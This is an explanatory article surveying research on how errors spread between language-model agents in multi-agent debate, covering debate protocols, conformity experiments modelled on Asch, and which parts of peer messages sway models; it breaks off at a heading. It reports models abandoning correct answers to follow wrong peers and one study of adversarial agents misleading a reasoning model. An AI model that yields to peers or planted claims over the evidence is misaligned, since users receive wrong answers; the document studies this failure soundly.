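# How errors spread between language-model agents without an attacker

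## What error contagion without an attacker means

A language-model agent is a language model that receives a task and messages, and produces answers or actions that others may read. Developers often have several agents work on one question and read each other's reasoning, hoping that each will catch the others' mistakes. But one agent can also make a mistake that the rest adopt, even though nobody is trying to mislead them.

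A school arithmetic problem is enough to show how an error can spread without an attacker. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) includes one from GSM8K, a standard collection of such problems. Mark is choosing between two party venues. One charges a flat 200 dollars but serves no food, which will cost him another 5 dollars per guest. The other charges 25 dollars per guest, food included. The task is to find the number of guests for which the two cost the same, which is ten, since 200 + 5 × 10 = 25 × 10. Suppose that three agents work on this separately and two of them get ten. The third leaves out the food, divides 200 by 25 and answers eight, in a clean derivation that expresses no doubt. Each agent then reads the other two solutions and answers again. The third keeps its answer of eight. The other two write that they had overcomplicated the problem and change their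 answers to eight.

This exchange is imaginary, but Wynn and colleagues recorded many real cases of an agent changing a right answer to a wrong one after reading other agents' messages. These correct-to-wrong flips occurred in debates among GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, all small models from 2023 and 2024.

### How a debate runs

The three agents in the example went through a multi-agent debate, a procedure that comes from *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* by Du, Li and colleagues (2023). Wynn and colleagues write it out formally, and a lighter notation is enough to follow it. In round 0, each agent $i$ receives the question $q$ and writes a response $r_i(0)$, reasoning and answer together, without seeing the others. In every later round $t$, the agent receives the question again, its own previous response $r_i(t-1)$, and the previous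 responses of all the other agents, $R_i(t-1)$. It then writes a new response:

$$r_i(t) \sim M_i\big(q,\; r_i(t-1),\; R_i(t-1)\big)$$

Here $M_i$ is the agent's language model, instructed by the debate prompt. The sign ~ means the model samples its response, so the same input can produce different answers on different runs. After the last round (Wynn and colleagues ran two), the most frequent answer becomes the final answer. If the responses are too long for the model's context window, another model call summarises them first.

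This formula has no term for whether a response is correct, and no step checks an answer against anything outside the group. The prompt, which follows the one by Du and colleagues, instructs each agent to use the others' reasoning "as additional advice". Agents therefore receive corrections and errors in the same way, and whether the group's answers get better or worse depends on how each model uses the advice.

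In some debates, agents speak in turn instead of all revising at once. In the experiments in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026), the order is fixed. The first agent proposes a solution, and each later one is told to improve the current solution and state whether it agrees. ChatEval, a system described in *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), also has its agents speak in turn, for two rounds by default, and gives them the roles of General Public, Critic and Scientist. Errors can spread faster when agents speak in turn. The last speaker may read a second-hand version of the first speaker's claim in the same round, whereas a claim needs a full round to get from one agent to the next when all agents revise at once.

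There are two common ways to combine the agents' answers into one at the end. One is a vote, which in its simplest form is a count of the agents' final answers. In *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025), each agent instead gets a numbered list of the final answers and replies with the number of the best one, so it can vote for a solution that is not its own. Becker and colleagues hold such a vote anonymously after the third turn. If there is a tie, the agents go another turn, and a debate still tied after the fifth turn counts as wrong.

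The other way is the last-speaker decision: the group's answer is whatever the final speaker says in the final turn. If that message contains only agreement, the previous speaker's last real answer stands in for it. Becker and colleagues call this rule "consensus", although the decision step itself does not check whether the others agree. (The word has a different meaning in distributed computing, where a consensus protocol is a procedure that makes all non-faulty members decide on one value.)

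The two rules can give different answers on the same transcript. If nobody in the party problem changes their mind and the agent with eight speaks last, a vote returns ten but the last-speaker rule returns eight. Under the last-speaker rule, the group is then wrong even though no agent influenced another. A wrong group answer therefore doesn't prove that an error has spread, and showing that requires tracking the individual agents' answers.

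### Where the first error comes from

Benign error contagion is the spread of a wrong claim from agent to agent when every agent follows the protocol and none intends to deceive. Becker and colleagues use "benign" in this sense for agents in a debate, and they study the case in which the falsehood enters through material that some of the agents have. Falsehoods can also enter in other ways, and the eight guests' wrong answer could have begun in at least three.

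The agent may have hallucinated, producing a false claim with no basis in its input, such as that venues with a flat fee normally include catering. It may have had a false document in its context, such as an outdated price list from a web search that still shows a buffet included at the first venue. Or it may have misread a correct text and skipped the clause about food. Each of these causes leads to the same equation, 200 = 25 × guests, and the same answer. Its peers see the equation and the answer but may be unable to tell which cause produced them.

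The distinction matters for reading the experiments because researchers can plant a false document much more easily than a hallucination. Becker and colleagues had Llama-3.3-70B write a plain false fact for each of their questions, then put it into the role description of one, two or all three agents as information that the participant has. The prompt did not warn these agents that the information might be false. Wynn and colleagues planted nothing in their debates, so the first errors were the models' own, and an answer alone does not show whether the model invented something or misread the question. Results from one design may not carry over to the other, because an agent with a document has something to cite.

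False material of this kind can look credible. Becker and colleagues recount a digital forensics experiment by Devharsh Trivedi (2026) in which models received an examiner's interpretation of file timestamps. The interpretation relied on the unsupported premise that Windows 10 stops updating last-access times by default. Most of the models confirmed it, even though they had the domain knowledge to object. These models were answering a human examiner, not working in a group of agents. In a group, the next agent reads each confirmation, and *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) describes how repeated endorsement of this kind can turn one agent's unsupported claim into a false consensus.

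Even if someone wrote the false document in bad faith, the contagion is still benign as long as the agents only treat a claim as true and reason from it. Prompt infection is a deliberate attack in which an injected instruction makes agents pass that same instruction on to others. A false price list contains no such instruction, and spreads only if agents use it in their reasoning.

An error spreads when another agent adopts it, either as its own answer or as a premise for further steps. An agent that writes "one solution gives eight, but it forgets the food" has repeated the error but rejected it, so the error has not spread. Researchers often call a measured shift in an agent's answer towards its peers' answers "conformity". The term comes from experiments on people, but when applied to language models it does not imply that the model feels social pressure.

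### Spread or coincidence

Agents can all end with the same wrong answer without the error having spread between them. The agents in a debate are usually copies of one model, with the same gaps in knowledge and the same reading habits, so they can make the same mistake without communicating. In the party problem, all three might have skipped the clause about food in round 0, before they had read each other's answers. The last round would still show three agents answering eight, so someone who saw only that round could not tell whether the error had spread or each agent had made it separately.

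Agents that do not communicate often make the same error. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, gave 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, to five GPT-4o agents that could not see each other. The five disagreed on only 1,048 of the questions. Their majority answer was right on 76.22 per cent of the full set and so wrong on about 1,165 questions. Even if the majority was wrong on every disputed question, all five agents independently gave the same wrong answer on at least 117 others. The true number is probably much higher, since 37 per cent of the individual answers to the disputed questions were right. Hao and colleagues specify that "independently" here means without communication, since the errors are plainly not statistically independent.

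Counting every changed answer as peer influence can badly overstate that influence, because models change their answers when a prompt asks them to think again, even if they have read nothing new. On the disputed questions, Hao and colleagues asked each GPT-4o agent to reconsider with no message from any peer, and 37 per cent of the answers changed. They then ran the same agents from the same starting answers, this time showing them their peers' answers without the reasoning. The agents changed 2,436 answers in this second run, but 1,342 of those (55 per cent) had also changed in the run without peers, though not always to the same new answer.

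Models vary widely in how often they change their answers without peers. On the same test, the rate was 12 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 74 per cent for Qwen3-Plus. The rate also depends on how the request is phrased. On GPQA-Diamond, a harder set of science questions, GPT-4o changed 8.8 per cent of its answers after a neutral request to answer again and 16.7 per cent after an explicit request to reconsider. No general correction factor will therefore work, and each experiment needs its own control group of agents that do not communicate, with the same model and as nearly as possible the same prompt.

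The right control depends on what one wants to rule out. Wynn and colleagues compare the vote after the debate with an independent vote, which is the majority among the answers the agents gave before reading each other's. This comparison takes little computation and shows whether the debate was worth holding. It does not isolate the effect of the peers, because the debating agents also had extra rounds in which to revise.

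*Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) closes that gap with control agents that answer the same questions over the same number of rounds and receive the same message each time, minus the other agents' responses. Compared with this control, debate raised wrong unanimity, the share of questions on which all agents end with the same wrong answer, by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points in Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. Shared blind spots and second thoughts affect both groups, so the difference is good evidence that communication itself produces some of the shared errors, at least in models of this size.

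Experiments that plant a false document need another design. If all three agents read the same false passage, they may all go wrong because of the passage, without any contagion between them. If only one reads it and the group still answers correctly, the other two may have simply outvoted it, which they could have done without discussion. Becker and colleagues therefore compare each debate with the majority answer from three separate samples of the same model, with the same number of samples exposed to the passage. Without this comparison, outvoting would look like proof that discussion protects a group against misinformation.

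### Faults that stay put

Engineers dealt with unreliable group members long before language models existed. In distributed computing, a Byzantine fault is arbitrary behaviour by a member of a system. The member may stop responding, send garbage, or report different values to different neighbours, whether out of malice or because a chip has failed. The name comes from a puzzle in which the generals of a Byzantine army must agree on a plan by messenger, although some of them may be traitors. The definition doesn't depend on motive, so it may seem to cover an honest agent with a wrong answer.

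A fault bound is the largest number *f* of faulty members, out of *n*, for which a protocol provably keeps its guarantees. In the classic setting, *n* must be greater than 3*f*, so tolerating one faulty machine takes at least four machines in total. This appeals to designers because they can make a system reliable by choosing a plausible *f* and installing enough members, without knowing in advance which members will fail or how.

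A majority vote among three agents can likewise tolerate one wrong agent, but only if the other two stay right. In the party problem, one agent was wrong before the discussion and all three were wrong after it, though nobody tampered with an agent or broke the protocol. It is not clear whether the designer should have planned for one faulty agent or three. The two agents that changed their answers could be counted as not faulty because they followed the procedure, but then the guarantee covers only the procedure, and the group still gives the wrong answer, eight. It is also unclear whether any fixed *f*, the number of faulty agents a design tolerates, can describe a group in which a wrong member makes right members wrong.

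## How often models give up a right answer when their peers are wrong

In the party problem, two agents abandoned a right answer after reading one wrong solution. To measure how often models do this, researchers usually test one model at a time instead of running a debate, and they write the peers' answers themselves. This design comes from a classic experiment on people.

### From Asch's lines to a prompt

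In an experiment published in 1951, the psychologist Solomon Asch told participants they were taking a vision test. Each participant sat in a group that was shown a target line and three comparison lines, one of which was plainly the same length as the target. Everyone said aloud which line matched. The others in the group were Asch's helpers, and on some trials they all named the same wrong line before the participant spoke. Participants repeated the wrong answer on about 32 per cent of these trials. When one helper named the right line, the figure dropped to about 5.5 per cent.

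In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) give a language model a multiple-choice question and a list of previous responses in which all seven participants choose the same answer, say C. They then ask the model to answer. The researchers fix the seven responses in advance, so no other model is running. This makes little difference to the model, because it would receive a live peer's answer as text too.

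Beforehand, the model answers the same question alone, and only the questions it gets right count. Soffer and colleagues define the conformity rate as

$$\text{conformity rate} = \frac{\text{questions on which the model switches to the peers' wrong answer}}{\text{questions that it answered correctly alone}}$$

Models also change their answers when nobody disagrees with them, as Hao and colleagues showed, so some of these switches might have nothing to do with the peers. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*, tested 23 open-weight models of 14 to 70 billion parameters on MMLU, the older and easier version of MMLU-Pro. When the models abandoned a right answer, they switched to the peers' option 84 per cent of the time. Random switches would land on that option only one time in three, so wavering alone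 would not produce this result.

### Peers with a track record

*Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) introduced BenchForm, a benchmark that adds earlier rounds of answers to this design. It has 3,299 multiple-choice reasoning questions, and in each test six other agents answer before the subject model. In the Wrong Guidance protocol, the six give the same wrong answer in a single round, much as Asch's helpers did. In the Trust protocol, they give right answers for several rounds and a wrong one in the last. The Doubt protocol reverses this, with wrong answers in the earlier rounds and a right one in the last. Nobody tells the subject which of the earlier answers were right.

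The table gives results for the Qwen and Llama models. The last three columns show the percentage of a model's correct solo answers that became wrong in the final round, whether or not it chose the peers' option. The Correct Guidance column shows the percentage of its wrong answers that it corrected when all six peers were right.

| Model | Correct Guidance: wrong answers corrected | Wrong Guidance: right answers lost | Trust: right answers lost | Doubt: right answers lost |
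|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 98.7 | 95.3 | 79.4 | 27.5 |
| Qwen2-72B | 56.1 | 28.9 | 30.5 | 30.0 |
| Llama3-8B | 70.9 | 61.1 | 54.6 | 70.7 |
| Llama3-70B | 35.9 | 14.7 | 44.4 | 69.9 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 32.3 | 35.3 | 31.5 | 91.2 |
| Llama3.1-70B | 12.0 | 9.2 | 15.6 | 73.5 |
| Llama3.1-405B | 29.0 | 10.0 | 15.3 | 43.2 |

Weng and colleagues also varied how many of the six agents agreed. In their Doubt protocol, peers with a record of wrong answers give the right answer in the round that counts, and the conformity rate measures how often the model goes wrong despite their correct advice. As the majority shrank from six to three, this rate fell from 69.9 to 32.6 per cent for Llama3-70B. Because the majority was right in that round, these figures don't show that a smaller wrong group misleads a model less.

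Llama3-70B gave up 14.7 per cent of its right answers when the wrong peers had no track record, 33.9 per cent when they had been right in one earlier round, and 44.4 per cent when they had been right in five. GPT-4o's rate rose from 24.4 per cent with no track record to 37.9 per cent after five rounds. So an agent that is usually right misleads these two models more often when it errs. But Gemma2-27B's rate fell from 39.7 to 28.4 per cent.

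Hussain and Nielbo give a clearer comparison of the effect of the number of peers, because the majority in their test is always wrong. One wrong peer reversed 11.2 per cent of right answers on MMLU, and four who agreed on the same wrong answer reversed 22.8 per cent. Part of this increase may come from repetition alone, because each extra peer repeats the wrong answer in the prompt.

### Harder questions, more conformity

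Soffer and colleagues ran the experiment without any history on twelve open-weight models of 3 to 72 billion parameters, all released in 2024 or early 2025. The peers gave letters without reasons, and the model had to reply with only a letter. Across nine tasks, the models adopted the wrong answer in 13.3 per cent of trials on average, less than half the rate of Asch's participants.

On the eight tasks for which the study reports rates by model size, the two models with up to 4 billion parameters conformed in 27.8 per cent of trials, the six with 7 to 14 billion in 10.4 per cent, and the four with 27 billion or more in 7.1 per cent. The high rate for the smallest models is largely due to Llama-3.2-3B, which conformed in 40.8 per cent of trials over all nine tasks, while no other model exceeded 16.9 per cent. Across all twelve models, the correlation between size and conformity was not statistically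 significant.

Task difficulty was a better guide to conformity. Each model tended to conform most on the tasks that the other eleven found hardest, with an average rank correlation of 0.48. Small models had difficulty with a text version of Asch's lines, drawn as rows of equals signs. Five of them, none with more than 8 billion parameters, conformed more often on it than Asch's participants did. On the other eight tasks, which covered school science, academic knowledge and logical deduction, 87 of the 96 model-task combinations stayed at or below the human rate. But Qwen2.5-72B, the largest model in the study, exceeded that rate on MMLU-Pro, so even a model that resists on most tasks can conform about as often as people do when the questions are hard enough.

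Hussain and Nielbo found much higher rates on hard questions. When four peers agreed on a wrong answer, models gave up 54.8 per cent of their right answers on GPQA, the science test, and 71.0 per cent on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions without answer options. Across the 57 subjects of MMLU, conformity fell as accuracy rose, with a correlation of −0.92.

Guessing explains some of this effect, but not all of it. Many of a model's right answers on a hard multiple-choice test are lucky guesses, so giving one up doesn't mean the model abandoned something it knew. To reduce this problem, Hussain and Nielbo looked only at right answers that models had already kept when faced with one wrong peer. Four wrong peers still reversed 14.7 per cent of these on MMLU and 34.4 per cent on GPQA.

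In the experiments by Soffer and colleagues, average conformity dropped from 13.3 to 6.7 per cent when the models had to explain their reasoning step by step before answering. Larger models now conformed significantly less than smaller ones, and all 96 combinations on the eight tasks other than the line test were at or below the human rate.

### One ally, and peers of the same kind

Asch's participants nearly stopped conforming when a single ally gave the right answer, but the twelve models did not. Soffer and colleagues measured 14.1 per cent conformity with one correct ally among the seven peers and 13.3 per cent without the ally, a difference that chance could easily explain. Five models conformed more often with the ally, including Qwen2.5-7B, whose rate rose by 9.6 percentage points. All four models with at least 27 billion parameters conformed less, but by 3.5 points at most.

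Three or more allies reduced conformity in the models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The rate was 10.4 per cent with no ally, 13.5 with one, 11.5 with two, 6.0 with three and 2.9 with four. Four allies are a majority of the seven peers, so these models seem to have gone roughly by how many peers gave each answer. With step-by-step reasoning, a first ally raised no model's rate by more than 1.2 points.

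Hussain and Nielbo found a larger effect from a single ally than Soffer and colleagues did. In Hussain and Nielbo's experiments, one correct peer among wrong ones lowered conformity from 22.8 to 15.3 per cent on MMLU and from 71.0 to 54.9 per cent on SimpleQA. They tested no model below 14 billion parameters, which may account for part of the difference, but the drop was also larger than in the biggest models that Soffer and colleagues tested. On BenchForm, Weng and colleagues report that conformity fell sharply when one of the six agents dissented, except in Qwen2-72B, whose rate rose from about 30 to 39.9 per cent. A designer therefore can't assume that one agent with the right answer will keep the others from going wrong.

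Agents in a debate are often copies of one model, and Soffer and colleagues tested whether telling a model that its peers resemble it affects conformity. They told each model its own family and labelled its seven wrong peers as members of either that family or the GPT family. Conformity was 16.4 per cent with peers from the model's own family and 13.3 per cent with unlabelled peers. Ten of the twelve models conformed more with peers from their own family, but the average difference was not significant. When the wrong peers were labelled as GPT models, the rate fell to 6.9 per cent. None of the prompts told a model that its peers were exact copies of it, so the effect of telling it this is unknown.

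Other labels had similar effects. Describing the wrong peers as fellow AI assistants, in a study that also included humans, raised conformity to 17.4 per cent, a significant increase. When peers were divided into a meaningless Group Blue and Group Green, conformity was 16.4 per cent if the wrong peers were in the model's own group and 4.2 per cent if they were in the other. These labels carried no information about which peers were more likely to be right, so the models were responding to the labels themselves. When the wrong majority came from the model's own group, adding an ally from the other group backfired, raising conformity from 16.7 to 21.4 per cent. Step-by-step reasoning removed most of these differences.

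### Newer and larger models

BenchForm shows that larger models in the same family give up far fewer right answers. With wrong peers and no history, Qwen2 lost 95.3 per cent of its right answers at 7 billion parameters and 28.9 per cent at 72 billion. Llama3.1 lost fewer than the older Llama3 at both 8 and 70 billion parameters. Hussain and Nielbo, however, compared models from 19 families and found no relation between conformity and the number of parameters active for each token. Conformity rates for individual models on MMLU ranged from 1.8 to 83.7 per cent, and the more accurate models conformed less.

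These results are compatible if size affects conformity mostly through what a model knows. Soffer and colleagues found that larger models solved far more of the questions alone, and both they and Hussain and Nielbo found that models conform more on material they find harder. A larger model would then resist its peers on more questions, but could still be swayed on those near the limit of what it can solve.

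Reasoning models can also be misled by their peers. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026), OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini worked with GPT-4o agents acting as adversaries. Its accuracy fell as the number of adversaries rose, and dropped markedly once three of them formed a majority.

For current frontier models, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, used a different method. They tested GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon on ten sentences with a missing word. Each model filled in each blank 100 times, which showed the words it tends to use. It then chose 100 times among four options, first alone and then after reading that *n* other participants had all picked one particular word.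 For each pair of words under test, the participants picked the one that the model chose less often alone. The conformity shift is

$$\Delta_n = \hat{s}_n - \hat{s}_0$$

where $\hat{s}_0$ is the share of trials in which the model chose that word alone, and $\hat{s}_n$ the share with *n* participants.

In one sentence with a missing word, a student who has studied for weeks cannot shake a feeling of ____ when she sees the trigonometry problems in her exam. The options included "dread" and "anxiety", and GPT-6 Sol never chose "anxiety" when it answered alone. It chose "anxiety" in 22 per cent of trials when one other participant had chosen it, 96 per cent when five had and 68 per cent when ten had. It never chose "excitement" when the other participants did.

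The same pattern held across the six models. When the participants picked another word that the model often used, the average shift was 22 points with one participant and 49 with ten. Most of the increase had occurred by the fifth participant. With ten participants, the average shift was 30 points towards words that the model had not used but that were close in meaning to its favourite, and zero towards words far from it in meaning. The average shift between words a model already used ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash, though each model's average is based on at most eight questions.

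These results don't measure how often models give up a right answer, because "anxiety" is also a good answer. The words far in meaning are the closest equivalent to Asch's wrong lines, and the frontier models kept their own answers when peers gave those words. But the sentences were easy, and the older models yielded most on hard questions. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou suggest that a group might still lead a model far from its own answer through a series of small, plausible steps. They did not test this.

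### When the peers are right

A model that never changed its answer would have a conformity rate of zero, but debating with it would be pointless, because it could never accept a correction. A report of a conformity rate should therefore also give the rate at which the model gives up a wrong answer when its peers are right.

Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, measured both in four open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using 2,500 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered alone, read six scripted peer answers and answered again. The peers were all wrong, all right or mixed. In the mixed group, three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. The table shows how each rate, in per cent, changed between the mixed group and the unanimous one.

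| Model | Right answers lost, mixed → all wrong | Wrong answers corrected, mixed → all right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1 → 95.5 | 55.6 → 98.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 51.7 → 61.3 | 24.4 → 39.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10.5 → 18.4 | 3.2 → 5.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.8 → 79.6 | 44.0 → 59.0 |
| All four | 15.6 → 62.9 | 32.7 → 51.5 |

Compared with a mixed group of peers, unanimous wrong peers raised harmful revisions by 47.3 points, while unanimous right peers raised helpful ones by only 18.8. Qu and colleagues conclude that models are easier to mislead than to correct. This comparison exaggerates the gap because the right answer already has the most votes in the mixed group. That group corrects many errors, so a unanimous right group has fewer left to correct. Under unanimous groups alone, the rates are closer, at 62.9 per cent for harmful revisions and 51.5 per cent for helpful ones, and Qwen2.5-7B follows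 the group nearly every time, right or wrong. Qu and colleagues also note that the questions a model first gets wrong are probably harder, and that seeing only the letter of a peer's answer doesn't help the model solve them.

Even so, an accurate model has more to lose than to gain, because it has more right answers than wrong ones. Let *p* be the share of questions it gets right alone, *h* the share of those it loses to unanimous wrong peers, and *b* the share of its wrong answers that unanimous right peers correct. Suppose the peers are unanimously wrong on a share *w* of the questions it had right, and unanimously right on a share *c* of those it had wrong. Leaving other cases aside, its accuracy changes by

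$$(1-p)\,c\,b \;-\; p\,w\,h$$

With the average rates from Qu and colleagues and a model that is right 80 per cent of the time, this comes to 0.103*c* − 0.503*w*. The model would break even only if *c*, the rate at which its peers are right when it is wrong, were about five times *w*, the rate at which they are wrong when it is right.

Real messages contain explanations, which can correct an agent as well as mislead it. Hao and colleagues identified 487 cases in which a GPT-4o agent adopted a peer's answer only after reading the peer's full reasoning. The agent moved from wrong to right in 30 per cent of these cases, from right to wrong in 34 per cent, and from one wrong answer to another in the rest.

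Models that rarely give up right answers also tend to accept few corrections, so a low conformity rate can be misleading. Gemma-2-9B was the hardest of the four models to mislead, but it accepted only 5 per cent of corrections. In BenchForm, Llama3.1-70B gave up just 9.2 per cent of its right answers when its peers were wrong, and accepted only 12 per cent of corrections when they were right. Prompts meant to make models more independent can also make them less likely to accept corrections. Hussain and Nielbo tested a prompt that asks a model to reflect on its answer. On MMLU, models given this prompt kept 7.9 points more of their right answers under pressure but accepted 15.3 points fewer corrections.

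Soffer and colleagues' good result for step-by-step reasoning counts only lost right answers, so it doesn't show whether reasoning also blocks corrections. Qu and colleagues found that reasoning cut harmful revisions from 63.9 to 36.5 per cent when peers were unanimously wrong, but also made helpful revisions rarer. Hussain and Nielbo found the same trade-off on GPQA and SimpleQA, but not on the MMLU subjects in which models can reliably work out the answer themselves. There, reasoning raised the share of right answers kept by 7.2 percentage points and the share of corrections accepted by 9.6. They argue that a sound derivation gives the model something to check its peers' answers against, while a prompt that only calls for independence makes the model favour its own answer more, whether right or wrong.

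## What in a peer's message changes the answer

In the party problem, the agent with the wrong answer sends its peers the number eight and a derivation, in wording that expresses no doubt. The prompt labels the text as another agent's solution. Any of these could make the peers change their answers, and most experiments on conformity vary several of them together. To find out which ones matter, researchers have to vary them one at a time.

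### An answer without a speaker

In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, Hu and Qu (2026) examined whether a wrong answer still sways a model when it isn't attributed to a peer. They tested six open-weight models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on seven sets of questions about science, academic subjects, common misconceptions and logical reasoning. Each model first chose an option alone, then read six lines that all gave the same answer, and chose again without writing out any reasoning. When the lines were wrong, they named whichever wrong option the model had rated most likely.

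In the version without a speaker, the lines repeat "The answer is B". Other versions attribute the same answer to numbered people, to named people who speak more loosely ("I'm fairly sure the answer is B"), or to a panel of expert professors. As a baseline, Hu and Qu asked the models to double-check their answers without showing them any lines. The table gives the percentage of right answers that models lost when all six lines were wrong, and the percentage of wrong answers they corrected when all six were right.

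| What the model read | Right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Request to double-check, no lines | 10.3 | 7.6 |
| Six lines with no speaker | 66.5 | 63.1 |
| Six numbered people | 57.4 | 55.5 |
| Six named people, loosely worded | 66.8 | 63.4 |
| Panel of expert professors | 79.4 | 78.4 |

The bare lines reversed two thirds of the right answers, so most of the apparent conformity in this test occurs without a peer. Attributing the lines to numbered people lowered the reversal rate on average, but the effect varied by model. The rate fell from 91.8 to 60.9 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B and rose from 68.6 to 77.8 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B. Attributing the lines to an expert panel raised the rate in all six models. Most of that increase came from the sentence introducing a panel of professors, and the label "Expert" on each line added little.

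To check whether the models were merely copying a letter they had just read, Hu and Qu made the lines name an option that did not exist, such as E on a question with options A to D. The models lost only 15.2 per cent of their right answers, fewer than the 19.7 per cent they lost after six neutral reminders to read the question carefully. The lines therefore have to name a real option to have much effect. Their exact wording mattered little, since six different paraphrases still reversed 65.9 per cent of right answers. When Hu and Qu hid the options from two of the models and let them answer in their own words, the bare lines led to wrong answers in 75.4 per cent of cases. But the same models also answered wrongly in about 49 per cent of cases when merely asked again, so the lines added less here than in the main test.

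Hu and Qu tested how much of a majority's effect comes from repetition by comparing copies of one unattributed assertion with the same number of differently named speakers in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. A single unattributed assertion reversed 91.6 per cent of right answers, and six copies reversed 74.7 per cent. One named speaker reversed 51.3 per cent, three reversed 68.6 per cent and six reversed 62.7 per cent. (These rates are not comparable with the table, which covers more models and questions.) Hu and Qu suggest that models may treat repeated assertions as accumulating evidence, but the fall from one copy to six counts against this. The test shows that one unattributed assertion can have more effect than six named speakers who agree.

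An answer with no named speaker may still carry some authority, because a model could take "The answer is B" as coming from whoever wrote the prompt, who may well know the answer, whereas "Person 3" might be guessing. But the effect doesn't seem to depend on a trustworthy source. When Hu and Qu presented the wrong answer as part of a corrupted log, models still lost 67.7 per cent of their right answers, compared with 74.8 per cent when it was presented as coming from an unknown webpage and 80.4 per cent when it was presented as a retrieved reference.

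### What the reasoning adds

Agents in a debate usually read whole responses, not single letters. Batra and colleagues examined the parts of such responses separately. They ran debates among three copies of Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B or Gemma-4-E4B on 2,400 questions, split equally among knowledge and reasoning, moral judgement, and safety (including when to refuse a request). As before, control agents had the same number of turns but didn't see their peers' responses.

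Counting changed answers would miss a message that makes a model waver without changing its answer, so Batra and colleagues used a finer measure. They add the opening of the final-answer line to what the agent has read, so that the next thing it writes should be an option letter, and they record the probability that the model gives to each letter. If *X* is the agent's previous answer and *Y* the answer of a peer who disagrees, the log-probability margin is

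$$m = \log p(Y) - \log p(X)$$

The margin is negative when the model's own answer is more likely, zero when the two answers are equally likely, and positive when the peer's is more likely. Suppose a model gives its own answer a probability of 60 per cent and the peer's 20 per cent. The margin is then log(0.2/0.6), or −1.10. A message that adds 0.59 raises the margin to −0.51, so the model's own answer is still more likely, while one that adds 1.31 raises it to 0.21, which makes the peer's answer more likely.

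Batra and colleagues found that, in Qwen, peer messages cut down to the final-answer line raised the margin by 0.59 on average, while messages with that line removed raised it by 1.31. The reasoning therefore accounted for 69 per cent of the sum of the two effects in Qwen, and it accounted for 60 per cent in Gemma. For Llama, they give the share only for the questions on values, where it was 66 per cent.

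These shares probably overstate what an argument does by itself. Removing the last line of the wrong solution to the party problem would still leave "200 ÷ 25 = 8" in the derivation, so the model reading it would still see the answer. The two effects also add up to about the complete message's effect only in Qwen. In Llama the complete message had more effect than its parts combined, and in Gemma it had less.

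Even so, reasoning matters more here than the large effect of bare answers in Hu and Qu's test suggests. One reason may be that a debating agent can see its own earlier solution. Ni (2026), in *Position Matters More Than Channel*, tested this in Qwen3.5-27B, a larger model, which explained its reasoning in a few sentences before each answer. Ni chose MMLU-Pro questions that the model answered correctly only some of the time. A note saying that another participant had chosen a particular wrong option reversed 27.6 per cent of the model's right answers, or 40.2 per cent if a false argument followed. When the prompt also contained the model's own earlier solution, the rates dropped to 1.9 per cent for the note alone and 20.5 per cent with the argument.

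A bare answer had almost no effect on this model when it could see its own working, but a false argument still reversed a fifth of its right answers. Seeing its working also made the model less likely to correct its mistakes. A bare note naming the right option corrected 80.2 per cent of wrong answers when the working was hidden, but only 23.3 per cent when it was visible. A right note with a true argument still corrected 71.4 per cent. Ni's figures aren't directly comparable with those of Hu and Qu, whose smaller models read six lines and could see their earlier letter but no reasoning. But they suggest that tests with bare answers exaggerate how easily a bare answer sways an agent in a debate.

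The position of a message can matter as much as its content. On questions that Qwen3.5-27B otherwise almost never missed, adding a wrong note without an argument led to errors 10.9 per cent of the time when the note was in the system message, which comes before the question, and 21.7 per cent when it came just after the options. When the note included a false argument, the earlier position produced more errors, with 67.2 per cent just before the question and 40.4 per cent after the options. Two debate prompts with the same messages in a different order may therefore spread errors at different rates, although Ni did not run debates.

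### Decisions made before the reader reasons

Batra and colleagues found that when an agent changes its answer after reading its peers, the new answer often comes before the reasoning the agent writes for it. They took multiple-choice responses in which an agent had changed its answer, deleted all the reasoning it had written after reading its peers, and made it answer immediately. This immediate answer matched the new answer in 65.4 per cent of cases for Qwen, 52.4 per cent for Llama and 48.5 per cent for Gemma.

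Among control agents that changed their answers without seeing any peers, the corresponding figures were 22.3, 35.4 and 12.6 per cent. The peers' messages had therefore often determined the change before the agent reading them wrote anything, and its reasoning then justified a choice it had already made. The peers' arguments may still have influenced that choice, since the agent had already read them.

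The result held when Batra and colleagues replaced Qwen's reasoning with neutral filler of the same length. A second check, using reasoning about a different question, is harder to interpret. The match rate fell to 52.6 per cent in debate but rose to 48.0 per cent among the control agents, almost closing the gap. Perhaps unrelated reasoning makes a model more likely to abandon its old answer, and since many of the questions have only two options, it then picks the other one.

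Writing out their reasoning also seldom protected agents from a peer's influence. In 97 to 99 per cent of the cases where agents kept their answer, they had already settled on it before writing, so few can have first leaned towards a peer's answer and then reasoned their way back. Soffer and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning halved conformity, which seems to conflict with this result. But agents in a debate have already reasoned about the question before they read their peers' answers, so reasoning again may add less.

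### Whose name is on it

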